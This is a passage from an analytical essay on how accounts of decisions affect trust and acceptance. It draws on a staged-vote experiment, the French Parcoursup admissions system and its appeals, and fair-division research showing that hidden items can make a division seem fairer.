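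The effect on trust was only about 0.18 standard deviations for those who had done an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested in the process and reacted more negatively when they lost. The interview did make people feel more heard.

The researchers had staged the votes so that every decision went against the participant, and had selected the people in the chart so that their average support matched the announced result. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage, for example, saw a crowd that mostly opposed it and were told it had failed, while opponents were shown the reverse.

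This is a sensible way to study how people react to losing, because it ensures that everybody loses. But it also means that participants were mistaken when they said they better understood how the group had reached its decisions, since the researchers had fixed the results in advance. One participant who hadn't seen the chart correctly suspected that the process was "rigged". Another, who had seen it, wondered whether the percentages were real but was reassured by hearing their own recording, although the researchers had chosen the crowd around it.

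A dishonest government could use a similar chart to win consent for a decision it had already made. Evaluations of such tools should therefore test what people understand, not just ask whether they feel they understand. Gonczarowski and colleagues did this for matching algorithms with questions that had right and wrong answers. For a vote, researchers could ask whether the result would have changed if ten people had voted differently, which it would not have in this experiment.

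### French university admissions

People can also reject a decision after receiving a true account of it. The French admissions system that the Parcoursup platform replaced in 2018 had often drawn lots between applicants of equal merit for popular subjects such as medicine, law and psychology. France's highest administrative court found in December 2017 that this had no legal basis.

Tajouri and colleagues describe Parcoursup's method as the Gale–Shapley algorithm, another name for deferred acceptance. By their account, applicants now submit up to ten unranked choices, universities respond between May and July, and the applicants then decide. The description is at best partial, because in the usual version of deferred acceptance a computer starts from each applicant's ranking. Parcoursup applicants don't give a ranking when they apply, so they have to carry out part of the algorithm themselves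 by choosing between offers.

A complete description of the matching would show why a place went to the next person on a university's list, but not why a rejected applicant was lower down, which is what most applicants want to know. Universities set their own criteria, which can vary even between departments, and some assess applicants by hand while others use their own software.

Tajouri and colleagues count about 23,000 formal appeals a year, and a single department may also receive 500 to 1,000 direct requests. Universities often answer these with standard letters because their staff don't have time to write individual replies.

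The number of appeals doesn't measure how good the accounts are, since somebody may appeal after receiving a good account or give up after a bad one. The applicants' complaint that merit should decide is more informative, and arguments about legality don't address it. The head of one psychology department admits that very good candidates may miss out because there aren't enough places. The same person describes relying on grades instead of motivation as "more practical and more protective for teaching teams", which explains why staff would like the method but doesn't give applicants a reason to accept it.

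Better accounts might not have satisfied these applicants either, since there would still have been no more places. Tajouri and colleagues recommend a real dialogue between universities and applicants, but they don't test whether it would reduce appeals.

### How accounts mislead

An omission alone can persuade people of something false. *The Fairness Fair* (Hosseini, 2024) describes research on dividing items that can't be split. Suppose Ann gets a bicycle and a lamp, while Ben gets a radio. Ben prefers the radio to the bicycle alone, but he would rather have both of Ann's items than the radio. The division isn't envy-free, but it satisfies a weaker axiom because removing one item, the lamp, from Ann's share would end Ben's envy.

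The organiser could also hide the lamp from Ben. He would then see nothing to envy, although he would still have the same radio. In an experiment that Hosseini cites, people considered divisions with hidden items fairer than comparable divisions that satisfied only the weaker axiom. Hosseini cautions that such studies used highly simplified examples. But an organiser who measured success by perceived fairness would have a reason to hide the lamp.

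Other accounts are true but useless to the person who receives them. Parcoursup offers applicants technical help that focuses on the design of the algorithm, but they would prefer advice on whether to include a particular course or university among their choices. The help may be accurate, and an engineer might find it valuable, but it doesn't help a student decide where to apply. A university or ministry that provides such help may wrongly believe that it has answered people's questions.

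A justification can be valid and still fail because the recipient rejects its norm, as the appeal to legality did with the French applicants. An appeal to merit might do better, and for some master's courses it would apparently also be true. Tajouri and colleagues cite the director of a law programme who says that selection is based on grades, although the regulations forbid this. The official record instead gives rejected candidates a "satisfactory" level and successful ones an "excellent" level. If the university told rejected candidates that the others had better grades, many of them might accept that, but the university would also be admitting that it had broken the rules.
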